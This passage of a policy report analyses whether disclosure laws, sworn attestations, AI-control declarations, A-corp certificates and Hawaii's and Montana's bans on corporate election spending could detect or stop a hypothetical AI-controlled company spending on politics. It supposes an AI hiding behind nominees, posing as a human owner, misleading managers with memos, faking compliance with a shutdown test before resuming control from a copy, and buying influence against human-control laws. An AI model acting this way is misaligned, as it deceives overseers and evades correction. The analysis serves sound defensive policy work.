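Alaska requires donors to disclose the "true source" of some large contributions, according to Alaska Public Media's *U.S. Supreme Court may consider Alaska’s ‘dark money’ disclosure rules* (2024). Under the state's definition, a company that earned the money by selling goods or services is a true source, but a group that received it as a gift is only an intermediary. Donors have a strong reason to comply, because the penalty for misreporting the source can equal the whole contribution, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska's *Smith v. Helzer* (2022). By comparison, the FEC fined Marathon Petroleum 8.5 per cent of what it had illegally given.

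San Francisco requires some political advertisements to include the names of donors to the committee that paid for them, and of those donors' own donors. The Ninth Circuit declined to block the requirement in 2023. If an AI-controlled LLC gave to a nonprofit that gave to the committee, the LLC's name could appear on the advertisement, but not if the money passed through a second nonprofit first.

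State rules can also leave out whole categories of spenders. New Mexico exempts super PACs that report to the FEC. *Federal PACs exploit loophole to dodge NM disclosure rules* (Childress, 2026) describes how one of them, American Energy Action Fund, spent heavily in the state's 2026 primary. Voters could not find out from state records who had paid or how much.

The DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats in Congress first introduced in 2010, would apply similar principles to federal elections. A company, union or nonprofit that spent more than $10,000 on campaigning in an election cycle would have to report to the FEC within 24 hours. It would have to name donors who gave it $10,000 or more, except those who had barred it from using their money for campaigning. The bill also covers money that one group gives another for election spending, so passing money through an extra nonprofit would not hide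 the donor.

Recent versions of the bill would also make some companies list their beneficial owners, but an AI-controlled company could probably list its nominee. The bill has never become law. It passed the House in 2010 but fell one vote short of the 60 it needed in the Senate, and a 2022 Senate vote ended 49–49. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but they would probably still need Republican votes to reach 60, and President Trump could veto the bill.

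### Ownership rules in New York and Britain

New York's LLC Transparency Act was meant to make LLCs that operate in the state name their beneficial owners. Its definitions were copied from the federal Corporate Transparency Act, so when the US Treasury exempted American companies from the federal law in March 2025, New York's law would no longer cover most of the LLCs it was meant for. Legislators passed a bill to restore the law's coverage, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. The law took effect the next month only for LLCs formed outside the United States, so a Delaware LLC does not have to report anything. Even if the coverage were restored, only officials would see the names, because the state's database is not open to the public.

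British law relies on the recipient of a political donation to check that the donor is eligible. A political party may accept money from a company only if the company is registered in the UK and carries on business there, and it must return money from a donor that does not qualify. The company need not have made a profit, so critics have long warned that a foreign owner could donate through a British subsidiary that had earned almost nothing.

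The Representation of the People Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2026, proposed stricter tests of a company's revenue and its connection with the UK, including who owns or controls the company. A revenue test would stop a shell company with no income of its own. An AI-controlled company that earned its money by selling translations to British customers would still pass. A test of ownership would stop a company with no human owner, but not one owned by a British nominee.

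Running a company without people is harder in Britain than in Delaware. Every UK company must have at least one human director, and in November 2025 the companies registry began to require directors and major owners to verify their identity. An AI would therefore need a real person, not an invented one, to satisfy these checks. That person could pass every check without making any of the company's decisions.

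### Lobbying and political advertising in the EU

The EU's transparency register covers lobbying of the European Parliament, the Council and the European Commission. An organisation must register before its lobbyists can meet commissioners. A registered company has to name the person legally responsible for it and estimate what it spends on lobbying, but it does not have to say who makes its decisions.

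Nonprofits that do not represent commercial interests must disclose more in the register. They must name any donor that supplied more than 10 per cent of their budget, if the amount was over €10,000. A $5 million gift to a nonprofit with a budget of $20 million would meet both conditions. But the nonprofit might not have to add the donor's name until its next annual update, and the law it was lobbying on could have passed by then.

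A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Each advertisement must name its sponsor and any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor, and a notice must show whether the money came from inside or outside the EU. The regulation covers messages about legislation as well as elections. Sponsors from outside the EU and European companies that outsiders own or control may not buy political advertisements in the three months before a vote.

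The EU's wording on ultimate control comes closer to identifying an AI than most American rules do. But an AI is not a legal entity, so a company it controlled could argue that it had no controlling entity to name. Because an AI is also neither a foreign citizen nor a foreign company, it might set up a company in Ireland and advertise up to polling day, as long as no American company owned the Irish one. The Irish company could not, however, buy political advertisements from Google or Meta, which stopped selling them in the EU when the new rules arrived.

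### Making a person sign for the decision

A legislature could require a named person to swear, for each large political payment, that they decided to make it. The closest existing model is a federal rule that requires companies buying certain broadcast advertisements to identify everyone who directs or controls the company. A stronger version of the sworn statement would also name anyone who could reverse the signer's decision or dismiss the signer for refusing to make the payment.

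An investigator could test the answer by asking the signer why the company chose this recipient and amount, then checking the signer's account against the company's emails, drafts and bank authorisations. If the signer approved a payment two minutes after being instructed to, the investigator could ask who sent the instruction. Random audits would allow these checks without a complaint, but auditors would need the power to see internal messages. The GAO does not have that power when it samples lobbying reports.

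A nominee could defeat the rule by lying. Some people would lie for a fee, especially if they lived abroad and had little fear of American prosecutors. Others might refuse if the form warned that a false answer could mean prison. Even a nominee who knew whoever was in charge only by an email address could reveal that somebody or something else controlled the company.

The rule would work less well if the AI deceived the company's managers. If the AI posed as a human owner and ordered the payment, an honest manager could not sign for the decision and would forward the form to the supposed owner, so the AI would need to find a real person to sign it. But the AI could also act as the company's research software and write a persuasive memo arguing that the company should support a particular super PAC. A manager who read the memo and agreed would sign the form believing it was true.

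When a manager approves a payment that an AI proposed in a memo, it is debatable whether the AI made the decision. If the manager can reject the memo and keep the job, a human controls at least that payment. If the AI would have the manager fired and give the same memo to a successor, the AI is in charge despite the manager's signature. The disclosure form could therefore require the signer to have met in person everyone who can fire them. An AI could hire an actor to attend the meeting, but the actor would then be another person who could reveal the arrangement.

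### Declaring that an AI is in charge

Another option is to make companies declare whether an AI system makes their political spending decisions. Existing rules on AI in politics mostly cover content, which doesn't show who makes those decisions. A company could have people write all its advertisements and still let an AI choose which candidates to support, or it could use AI to make advertisements that its human directors had planned in detail.

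A declaration of AI control would need a narrow definition. Many companies use AI to decide which voters should see an advertisement, and if all of them declared AI control, the public would learn nothing from the label. A better test of control is whether a person can stop a payment before it leaves the bank, replace the software, and keep both changes in place.

Officials could test whether an AI controls a company by watching a manager try to cancel a payment and shut down the AI. The company would fail if the manager could not do both. Passing would prove less than failing, because an AI that expected the inspection could allow the shutdown and resume control later from a copy on another company's servers. Officials might learn more from an unannounced visit or from records of who had changed the bank passwords over the past year.

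A nominee could falsely declare that no AI was in charge, and a manager who had been deceived could do so in good faith. A zero-member LLC could have its AI complete the form, and there might be nobody to punish for a false statement. Lawmakers could partly solve this by barring super PACs and nonprofits from accepting large gifts without a declaration signed by a person. The recipient's treasurer would then risk a penalty for failing to obtain one.

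The declaration would be useful even if nobody answered it truthfully, because a false declaration would be an offence even if the donation was otherwise legal. If an employee later found out that an AI controlled the company and reported it, officials could demand bank records and server logs without first finding another violation.

### Tying every AI action to a person

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a broader system for cases in which an AI causes harm and nobody can tell which AI did it or for whom. It argues that the law needs to connect every action by an AI to a human principal, the person on whose behalf the AI acts. The paper calls this "thin identity" and compares it to the rules that make banks verify who their customers are.

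One proposal is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. The A-corp would have to present a digital certificate identifying itself whenever it signed a contract or spent money. Anything it did without the certificate would have no legal effect for the company. The certificate would allow others to trace the A-corp's actions to its human owners, whom a court could hold responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

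If political payments carried these certificates, a super PAC could check automatically whether an AI-run company was offering it money. This would disclose AI control more clearly than any other rule described here. The certificates would be hard to forge, and officials could verify the owner's identity much as a bank does.

However, the system identifies an A-corp's registered owner, who could be a nominee with no idea what the company is doing. An AI could also hide by using an ordinary LLC instead and deceiving a manager into approving each payment, which would then look like any other payment by a person.

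Arbel and colleagues expect concealment because starting a new copy of an AI is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity, and because people who might be liable for an AI's actions will prefer not to be traceable. They conclude that voluntary adoption of the system would not be enough and suggest imposing it where AIs need outside services, such as access to US markets and computing power. For example, a cloud company could refuse to run an AI agent that had no registered owner. But the company would have to tell that agent apart from the software of millions of other customers, and an AI with its own hardware would not need a cloud company.

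LoPucki favoured banning companies run by algorithms because they would be most useful to criminals, whereas Arbel and colleagues think that a legal form for such companies, the A-corp, would make them easier to identify and sue. Both could be partly right, because A-corps might make honest AI-run businesses visible while dangerous ones still appeared to be run by humans.

### The case against disclosure

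The main legal obstacle to broad disclosure rules is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give the state's attorney general the names of their major donors. Two conservative nonprofits sued, and the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the requirement violated the First Amendment right to associate with others. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, but the state had seldom used the donor lists to investigate fraud.

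Under *Bonta*, a disclosure rule must be substantially related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored to it. A state therefore cannot collect everyone's names just because some might be useful later. The same principle could count against a law that required every American company to explain how it makes decisions so that the government could find a few that an AI controls.

In that case, a trial court found that the foundation's supporters had faced harassment and threats, and that California had accidentally published donor lists it had promised to keep secret, according to Midpage's *Americans for Prosperity Found v. Xavier Becerra*, a summary of an earlier stage of the case. The Supreme Court wrote that such risks "seem to grow with each passing year", as quoted in a Washington Examiner opinion piece against donor disclosure. Techdirt's *With First Choice Women’s Centers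 V. Davenport, The Supreme Court Managed To* (2026) describes another ruling, in 2026, as more protection for anonymous speech.

Disclosure paperwork can be hard for small groups to manage. Alaska's regulators found that a think tank called the Alaska Policy Forum had spent $643.20 of staff time on work connected with a ballot measure. The group therefore had to register, file reports and print the names of its three largest donors on its publications, according to the Manhattan Institute, which supports the group's appeal. The docket for *Alaska Policy Forum v. Alaska Public Offices Commission* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the US Supreme Court asked for a response to the appeal. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one question in the case is whether voters' interest in information can justify making a group name its donors when it discusses an issue but not the election.

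Disclosure can also mislead. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which has challenged Arizona's law too, argues that disclosure may name people who knew nothing about the advertisements they supposedly support. Arizona's notice to donors does not have to describe the advertisement, so a donor could agree to help an environmental group and later be named on an advertisement attacking a candidate they like. The National Taxpayers Union objects that donors in New Mexico must often give 22 months' notice to keep their money out of election spending.

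Supporters of disclosure can answer much of this with better drafting. *Bonta* was about charities' donor lists in general, not election advertising, and *Citizens United* upheld disclosure for election advertising by eight votes to one. Arizona lets donors opt out in advance and keeps their names secret where disclosure would create "a serious risk of physical harm". Its spending threshold for statewide campaigns is nearly 80 times what the Alaska Policy Forum spent. But a donor who fears only the loss of a job or customers would not qualify for the secrecy exemption.

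A rule about AI control could be easier to defend than a rule about donors, because a company could declare that a person makes its decisions without naming its supporters or revealing their beliefs. If the rule applied only to companies that spent at least $1 million on politics, small groups would have nothing to file. An AI has no home or family to protect from harassment, but the people around it do, including the nominee who signs the form, so the signer's address should stay confidential. California accidentally published confidential donor records, which is a reason to collect as little personal information as possible.

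Officials could use such a rule to harass corporate critics, and that risk is harder to remove. Legislators could reduce it by requiring random selection of companies for audit and a judge's approval for any deeper search. But these safeguards would slow investigators, and a campaign lasts only a few months.

### One $5 million gift under each rule

Suppose the translation LLC gives $5 million to a nonprofit on 1 September of an election year, and the nonprofit starts buying advertisements on 1 October, about a month before the vote. Under current federal rules, the public would usually learn the nonprofit's name but not the LLC's. The table shows what would be disclosed if the same gift paid for a campaign under each of the other rules. The DISCLOSE Act and the last three rows are proposals, shown as if they had been enacted.

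| Rule | What would come out | When | Would it show the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona's Proposition 211 | The LLC's name, as the original source | On the advertisements from 1 October, and in a report within five days of crossing the spending threshold | No |
| DISCLOSE Act | The LLC's name, and possibly its nominee as beneficial owner | Within 24 hours of the nonprofit's first large purchase, or of the gift if the LLC had to report it | No |
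| New York's LLC Transparency Act | Nothing, because the LLC is American | Never | No |
| EU transparency register | The LLC's name, if it supplied over 10 per cent of the nonprofit's budget | Possibly not until the next annual update | No |
| EU advertising regulation | The nonprofit's name, and that private money came from outside the EU | When each advertisement appears | No |
| UK donation rules | The nonprofit's name, if it passed the money to a party as its own | Quarterly, or weekly during a general election campaign | No |
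| Human attestation | The name of the nominee or manager who signed for the gift | 1 September, if the rule covered donors | Only if the signer knew and admitted it |
| Declaration of AI control | The LLC's answer | 1 September, if the rule covered donors | Only if the answer was true |
| A-corp certificate | That AI systems run the company, and who owns it | When the LLC made the payment | Yes, but only if it had registered as an A-corp |

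The British result would change if the nonprofit were only passing on the money on the LLC's behalf. The LLC would be the legal donor, and the party would have to return the money because a Delaware company is not allowed to donate. In Arizona, the nonprofit would have to warn the LLC and could not spend the gift before 22 September unless the LLC agreed. A second nonprofit in the chain could keep the LLC's name out of the report unless somebody asked for the name.

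When a group resists disclosure, the name behind its spending can come out much later, as a real case in New Mexico shows. Early in 2026, a Virginia corporation called Elevate New Mexico paid for advertisements urging people to send the state supportive comments on an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a planned data centre campus (Farris, 2026, *Updates on significant disclosure and nondisclosure cases*). State law requires a group to register within 48 hours of spending $2,500 on this kind of advertising, but Elevate refused.

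The State Ethics Commission sued Elevate in April. Elevate settled in August and then disclosed that it had received $3,667,000 from Yucca Growth, LLC. The public comment period had ended on 2 March, about five months earlier. Oracle, which had run its own campaign for the project, registered after the commission asked it to, and reported spending $3,444,500.

The LLC's name was still useful to the public because a company called Yucca Growth Infrastructure had applied for the permits, and anyone could see why a company with that name might want supportive comments. A reporter could learn much less from the name of a translation business with no permit application. If the rule also required a person to sign for the gift, the reporter could call that person, and would have about a month before the vote to find out whether they could explain the gift.

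## Can states deny companies the power to spend on elections?

A state would not need to know who controls a company if it kept every company from spending on its elections. Hawaii and Montana passed laws in 2026 that try to do this. Neither law mentions AI, but both would cover an AI-controlled company as they cover a supermarket or a charity. Opponents have challenged both laws in federal court, and the laws will probably fail unless judges accept a new theory about companies' right to spend.

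### Powers and rights

Tom Moore, a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, devised the theory. His paper for the think tank, *The Corporate Power Reset That Makes Citizens United Irrelevant*, argues that a company cannot have a right to do something unless it first has the power to do it. People are born able to speak and spend, but a company exists only because a state created it, and can do only what the law allows. By Moore's analogy, if the Supreme Court declared that people had a right to fly, they still couldn't, and nobody could blame the government for that.

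The idea that states choose companies' powers is old. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a corporation "possesses only those properties which the charter of its creation confers upon it". Early legislatures granted charters one at a time and kept them narrow. From the mid-1800s, states competed for business by letting companies do anything lawful. Virginia, which chartered the nonprofit Citizens United, gives its corporations "the same powers as an individual" to carry out their affairs. Moore argues that in the group's 2010 case, the Supreme Court decided only whether the government could restrict a power Virginia had already granted.

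If a state lets companies do anything lawful but fines those that buy campaign advertisements, it is banning the exercise of a right, and a court can strike the ban down. Under Moore's plan, the state would instead rewrite its company law so that companies lacked the power to buy such advertisements. A purchase would then be *ultra vires* (beyond the company's powers) and therefore void.

Almost every state has reserved the right to change its company law, including for existing companies. States also generally give out-of-state companies no more powers than they give their own, so Montana can limit what Delaware companies do in Montana without waiting for Delaware to change its law.

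Moore points out that Delaware already denies one kind of corporation, the private foundation, the power to spend on elections. This is weak support for the theory because federal tax law also forbids private foundations to campaign, so they have little reason to challenge Delaware's rule.

### What Hawaii and Montana passed

Hawaii's governor, Josh Green, signed Act 11 on 14 May 2026. In the state House, 41 Democrats and nine Republicans had voted for it and only one member, a Republican, had voted against it, according to Ballotpedia. The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026) reports that Montana's voters approved Initiative 194 on 3 November by 65 to 34 per cent, with 97 per cent of the vote counted.

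The table compares the texts of the two laws, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026) and the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*.

| | Hawaii's Act 11 | Montana's Initiative 194 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect, unless a court blocks it | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Entities covered | Business and nonprofit corporations, LLCs, limited partnerships, limited liability partnerships, housing cooperatives, credit unions and nonprofit associations | Any entity that owes its existence, legal status or limited liability to state law, including trusts and trade associations |
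| Out-of-state companies | Covered if they do business or hold property in Hawaii, or pay for election activity there | Covered if they do business or hold property in Montana, or pay for election activity there |
| Spending covered | Anything of value given or spent for or against a candidate, party, political committee or certified ballot question | The same, in any election held in Montana |
| Exempt | Individuals, public bodies, news and commentary, and committees that exist only for election work | Individuals, public bodies, news and commentary, and political committees |
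| Penalties | Suspension, loss of state contracts or tax exemption, extra reporting, loss of charter, or dissolution | Loss of limited liability and other privileges that Montana granted, until the company surrenders what it spent and meets other conditions |

An unusual clause in Hawaii's law invalidates the whole Act if a final court judgment limits the rule covering out-of-state companies, even for a single company. Legislators presumably did not want to bar Hawaiian companies from spending while mainland ones still could. But one out-of-state plaintiff could therefore invalidate the entire law by winning an exemption for itself.

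### The case against the laws

Critics say a state cannot avoid the First Amendment by calling a right a power. *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman: "The Supreme Court isn't engaged in a semantic game." Smith accepts that states can set rules for companies, but argues that they cannot make companies give up constitutional protections in exchange for the benefits of incorporation.

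Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, even when a government can withhold a benefit altogether, it cannot require the recipient to give up a constitutional right in exchange for it. Stephen Bainbridge, a corporate law scholar at UCLA, thinks Moore's plan is sound company law but would fail under this doctrine, as the Center for American Progress acknowledges.

Moore replies that nobody surrenders any rights, because people who form a company or buy its shares keep the same right to speak as before. He relies on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let the government refuse to pay for abortion-related work in a family planning programme. The clinics remained free to do that work outside the programme with other money.

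*Citizens United* is a serious obstacle to this reply. The majority wrote that a state may not require companies to give up First Amendment rights in exchange for advantages such as limited liability, which is almost exactly Smith's argument. An older case, *Terral v. Burke Construction Co.* (1922), poses a similar problem. The Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not cancel an out-of-state company's licence because the company had used the federal courts. Moore answers that Arkansas was punishing a company that had full powers, whereas his plan changes the powers themselves. But Hawaii could also end an out-of-state company's authority to do business there because of speech that *Citizens United* protects.

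Montana has already had one ban on corporate election spending struck down. Its voters passed the ban by initiative in 1912, angry at the political power of the mining company Amalgamated Copper. The state's supreme court upheld the law in 2011, citing that history of corruption. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision 5–4 in *American Tradition Partnership v. Bullock* (2012), in a brief unsigned opinion and without hearing argument. The Court saw no serious doubt that *Citizens United* applied to Montana's law.

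*Bullock* doesn't settle the new case, because the Court did not consider whether a state could withhold the power to spend. But it suggests that the justices are unlikely to accept a law with the same effect. Under either the 1912 law or Initiative 194, a Montana company could not lawfully buy an advertisement about a candidate for governor.

The Hawaii case also depends on how legislators worded the law. Moore had advised states to revoke all of companies' powers and then grant back a list that omitted political spending. He warned that if a state granted every power *except* political spending, a court might delete the exception. An earlier draft in Hawaii followed his advice, but a conference committee replaced that wording. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's report on the change, the new wording "prohibits certain entities from expending moneys" on elections, which sounds like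 an ordinary ban.

Moore also argues that courts could not fix the law even if they objected to it. A judge can strike out parts of a statute but cannot add new powers to it, and striking out the section that grants companies their powers would leave them with none. Hawaii's law includes a version of this threat. If a ruling would otherwise give companies back the power to spend on elections, the related grant of powers also becomes void.

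Moore's argument overlooks a simpler remedy. A judge could leave the statute alone and order the attorney general not to punish anyone under it. The plaintiffs in Hawaii have sued the officials who would enforce the law and want the court to block it. If the state responded that companies must now lose all their powers, it would seem to be punishing them for going to court, as Arkansas did in *Terral*.

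### Where the lawsuits stand

Two lawsuits challenge the Hawaii law. The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank that campaigns on legislation and ballot measures, sued in June 2026. Its lawyer, Owen Yeates, told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the law is too vague and that people use corporations to exercise their individual rights. For example, residents could no longer pool their money through a nonprofit to campaign on a ballot measure. They could still form a political committee, but the *Citizens United* majority did not accept that as a substitute for letting a company speak.

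The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, filed the second suit in September. Its *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) stresses that Act 11 silences organisations formed outside Hawaii, including the Chamber itself. A final victory that applied only to the Chamber could therefore void the whole Act.

Judge Leslie Kobayashi is hearing both cases. She heard arguments in the Grassroot Institute's case on 13 October and will use the written briefs to decide the Chamber's request for a temporary block, according to *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), a page run by a group that supports the law. She had not ruled on either request by 13 November.

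Several watchdogs and legislators have tried to help Hawaii defend its law. CREW's *The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii’s innovative solution* argues that the safeguards the Supreme Court expected to check corporate spending have failed. The judge refused to accept a brief from the Act's sponsor, Senator Karl Rhoads, and other supporters. Both liberals and conservatives have objected to the law, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Lines Drawn On Citizens United Might Surprise You* (2026).

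The Montana Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a challenge to the Montana Plan initiative before the election because it prefers not to review initiatives before voters pass them (Drew 2026, *Montana Supreme Court dismisses constitutionality challenge to 'The Montana Plan' initiative*). Opponents filed a federal suit on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The plaintiffs include the state Republican Party, which is not a corporation but says it depends on corporate money for its independent spending. The case went to Judge William Mercer, a Trump appointee (Winger 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*).

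Both laws could also be weakly defended in court. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, will not defend the initiative in federal court, according to Ambarian (2026) in *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*. In April, the Montana Supreme Court (2026) ruled that Knudsen had wrongly called a constitutional version of the plan legally deficient. Hawaii's attorney general leaves office on 7 December. In *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, Fukumoto (2026) urges state senators to ask Matthew Dvonch, the nominee for attorney general, for his position on the law.

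### How the laws would apply to an AI-controlled company

Suppose the Delaware translation LLC gives $5 million to a nonprofit, which buys advertisements about a ballot measure in Montana. Under the disclosure rules, an investigator would have to find the LLC behind the nonprofit and then the AI behind the LLC. Under Initiative 194, the investigator could stop at the nonprofit, because it isn't allowed to buy the advertisements with anyone's money. It wouldn't matter whether the LLC had a nominee, unsuspecting staff or no members.

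Both laws also cover ballot questions, where company money is likely to change the most votes. However, they apply only after officials have certified a question or submitted it to voters. An AI-controlled company could therefore pay for advertising against a proposal for human control of companies while supporters were still collecting signatures.

This simplicity has a major drawback. To stop an AI-controlled company that may not exist, a state would also bar every local shop and environmental group from spending its own funds on elections. Hawaii and Montana chose to do that because they object to corporate and undisclosed money in general.

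A state might find it easier to defend in court a narrower law that withheld the power to spend only from zero-member LLCs. No owner would have to give up any rights, so Smith's argument would be much weaker. Opponents could still object that the public has an interest in hearing the company's message. The law would also do little in practice, since an AI could hire a nominee to be the LLC's member. If the law also covered nominees, officials would have to prove who controlled the company, which is the problem that Hawaii and Montana avoided.

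### What the laws would not stop

Neither law restricts lobbying. The LLC could still pay a firm to lobby against a human-control bill in Honolulu, Helena or Washington, or join a trade association that did. Lobbying may be enough for a company that mainly wants to keep legislators from acting.

The laws also have limited reach in federal elections. Montana's covers any election held in the state, including races for Congress. Hawaii's uses the definition of a candidate in the state's campaign finance law, and the Chamber describes it as covering state elections and ballot initiatives, so it may not apply to federal races. FECA overrides state law "with respect to election to Federal office", which opponents could also cite against Montana's version. Supporters could answer that Initiative 194 is company law rather than election law. Even if both laws applied in full, they would protect elections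 for only four of the 435 House seats and four of the 100 Senate seats.

National super PACs may be a larger gap. Suppose the LLC gives $5 million to a super PAC that is active in thirty states, and the super PAC spends $300,000 in Montana. The super PAC's spending is legal because political committees may still spend there. The LLC broke the law only if its gift counts as supporting the committee in a Montana election, and Montana's text is unclear about how to treat money given for general use. Hawaii's wording is even less clear because it defines a political committee as one "established and maintained by a party".

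An AI-controlled company could also use the exemption for news. Both laws let companies publish genuine news, commentary and editorials, unless a candidate, party or political committee owns or controls the outlet. The company could run a local news site, which AI makes cheap to produce, and publish an endorsement every day. But a court might decide that a site with nothing but endorsements was not genuine.

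Individuals can still give as much of their own money as other laws allow. Moore told Osmonbekov that the initiative would not stop Elon Musk from writing "a big fat check" but would stop him from hiding it behind a nonprofit. An AI cannot give as an individual, and a straw donor who gave the LLC's money could become a witness. The AI could instead set up a political committee and persuade real people to make small donations, which neither law forbids.

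Some companies would break the law. Montana can take away only privileges it granted, and the LLC gets its limited liability from Delaware. Even an LLC formed in Montana might have little to lose. If a company loses limited liability, creditors can pursue its owners for its debts, but a zero-member LLC has no owners. A nominee owner would face that risk and might refuse the job.

Hawaii could suspend or dissolve a local LLC, but its list of penalties does not include a fine. By the time officials acted, the election might be over, the LLC's account empty and another company ready to replace it. The laws would work better against a company with something valuable to lose in the state, such as a warehouse or a large contract.

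### Laws against AI personhood

Some states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and inanimate objects, and in 2024 Utah forbade government bodies to recognise AI as a legal person. These laws would add almost no protection against an AI-controlled company, because the AI can act through the LLC without being a legal person itself.

A ban on AI management would be more useful. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would have barred AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Such a rule could invalidate an operating agreement that put software in charge of an Ohio LLC. It would also give investigators a violation to pursue even if the company's political spending was legal.

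But under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware's rules would still govern the management of a Delaware LLC operating in Ohio. A nominee manager would also satisfy an Ohio official who looked only at the paperwork.

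## How much durable influence could an AI-controlled company gain?

Because no law caps lobbying or independent election spending, an AI-controlled company's influence would depend mainly on how much it could spend and for how long. With $1 million a year, it could get meetings and perhaps a narrow exemption. With $100 million per election cycle, it might help block a bill. Even $1 billion a year probably could not buy general legal protection for AI-run companies, and spending that much would be very hard to hide. Most of these gains would fade once the company stopped paying or the public learned who had paid. Laws would last longer, because they stay in force until legislators repeal them.

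### Three budgets

Federal lobbying cost about $5.3 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce spent the most that year, $71.2 million, and the National Retail Federation ranked fiftieth with $10.8 million, according to Legis1, a service that compiles lobbying reports. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) finds from FEC reports that 929 outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, an average of about $4 million each. SLF PAC, a Republican super PAC, spent the most, $352 million.

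The table compares three possible budgets with these figures. An election cycle lasts two years, so $1 million a year is $2 million per cycle.

| Budget | If it all went to federal lobbying | If it all went to congressional elections |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a year | Less than a tenth of what the fiftieth-largest spender paid | Half the average for an outside group |
| $100 million per cycle | Third place, behind the Chamber and the National Association of Realtors | 2.7 per cent of what outside groups spent in 2026 |
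| $1 billion a year | More than the 50 largest spenders combined ($940.1 million) | 54 per cent of what outside groups spent in 2026 |

A budget of $1 million a year would pay for a lobbying firm, trade association dues and little else. OpenAI spends more than that on federal lobbying in a quarter, and Yucca Growth gave over three times as much for one public comment campaign in New Mexico. The lobbyists could get the company meetings with committee staff, who would read its proposals. They might also win a narrow exemption that nobody had a reason to oppose. If a state bill required every company to prove that a human controls it, for example, a trade association could ask legislators to exempt firms with less than $10 million in annual sales, arguing that the paperwork would burden small businesses. The translation LLC, with $5 million in sales, would be exempt without having mentioned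 AI.

A small state might be the best place to spend so little. Because of the internal affairs doctrine, the LLC needs only one state whose law lets software manage a company. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves through a "consensus algorithm", as Arbel and colleagues note. Legislators wrote those laws for groups that organise on a blockchain, not for AI systems, but the laws suggest that an unusual company can find a state that will accept it. That state could not protect the LLC from Congress, or from other states' rules on what the LLC does within their borders.

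With $100 million per cycle, the company could try to block a bill in Congress. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz had given about half that much by the end of March 2026, more than any other corporate donor from the crypto, AI and online betting industries. The $100 million would pay for about twenty primary campaigns like the one that replaced Al Green in Texas, and a few of those might make committee members reluctant to schedule a vote on human control. But general elections can cost far more. One group, Texas PAC, spent $181.9 million on a single Senate race, by Semblen's count. The company might also have to spend on state politics, where Meta alone was spending $65 million on super PACs to oppose legislators who support AI regulation.

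No organisation has ever spent anything near $1 billion a year on lobbying. The Chamber, the biggest spender of the past decade, spent $746 million over those ten years, according to Braseth, writing for the research group OpenSecrets. If the company spent its money on elections instead, the total would be $2 billion in one cycle, about three times the record $646 million that all companies together had reported spending, according to Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026).

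With $1 billion a year, or about $1.9 million for each member of Congress, the company could seek broad legal protection, such as a federal law that let AI systems run companies without human control and overrode any state law against it. But members would have no more time for meetings than before, and spending on this scale would probably provoke an opposing campaign. Such a law would also have to pass both houses of Congress, and research on elections gives little reason to think that advertising could win enough votes for an unpopular proposal.

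### Would the gains last?

A gain is durable if it lasts after the company stops paying, the majority in Congress changes, and the public learns that an AI directed the spending. The table applies these tests to what the three budgets might buy.

| Gain | If payments stop | If the majority changes | If the public finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hearing | Officials have less reason to take the next meeting | Lost if the official loses power | Officials would probably refuse further meetings |
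| A narrow exemption | Stays in force | Usually stays in force | At risk, since few others would defend it |
| A blocked bill | The bill can return in the next Congress | More likely to return if the new majority wants it | Likely to return with more support |
| A general shield | Stays in force | Stays unless the new majority can repeal it | At risk, but companies that rely on it would defend it |

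A company that blocks a bill has to block it again each time it is reintroduced. Suppose supporters of human control introduce a bill in every two-year Congress, and the company has a 90 per cent chance of blocking it each time. Its chance of blocking all five bills over ten years is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. A single loss would put the requirement into law. The company would also keep losing allies, because committee chairs lose their posts when their party loses its majority, and the House has changed hands four times since Republicans won it in 1994.

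The crypto industry had to pay for its influence again in the next election cycle. It spent $130 million on the 2024 elections and helped elect a friendly Congress. By March 2026 its policy agenda was still incomplete, and it had moved at least $288 million toward the midterms to keep Republicans in control, according to White (2026), in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*. Republicans lost both houses in those midterms.

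Influence lasts longer when it is written into law. In 2003 Congress barred Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, from negotiating drug prices, as the drug industry had wanted. A new Democratic majority in the House voted to lift the ban in 2007, but the bill fell short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. The ban lasted until 2022, when Democrats used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. The drug industry lobbied heavily throughout, so it is unclear how long the ban would have lasted without that lobbying. A rule about who may run a company probably would not qualify for the budget procedure, so a law protecting AI-run companies would be even harder to repeal.

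An exemption granted by an agency is easier to lose than one set by statute, because a later administration can withdraw it without Congress. The Treasury's exemption of American companies from reporting their owners is an example.

### What would keep officials on the company's side?

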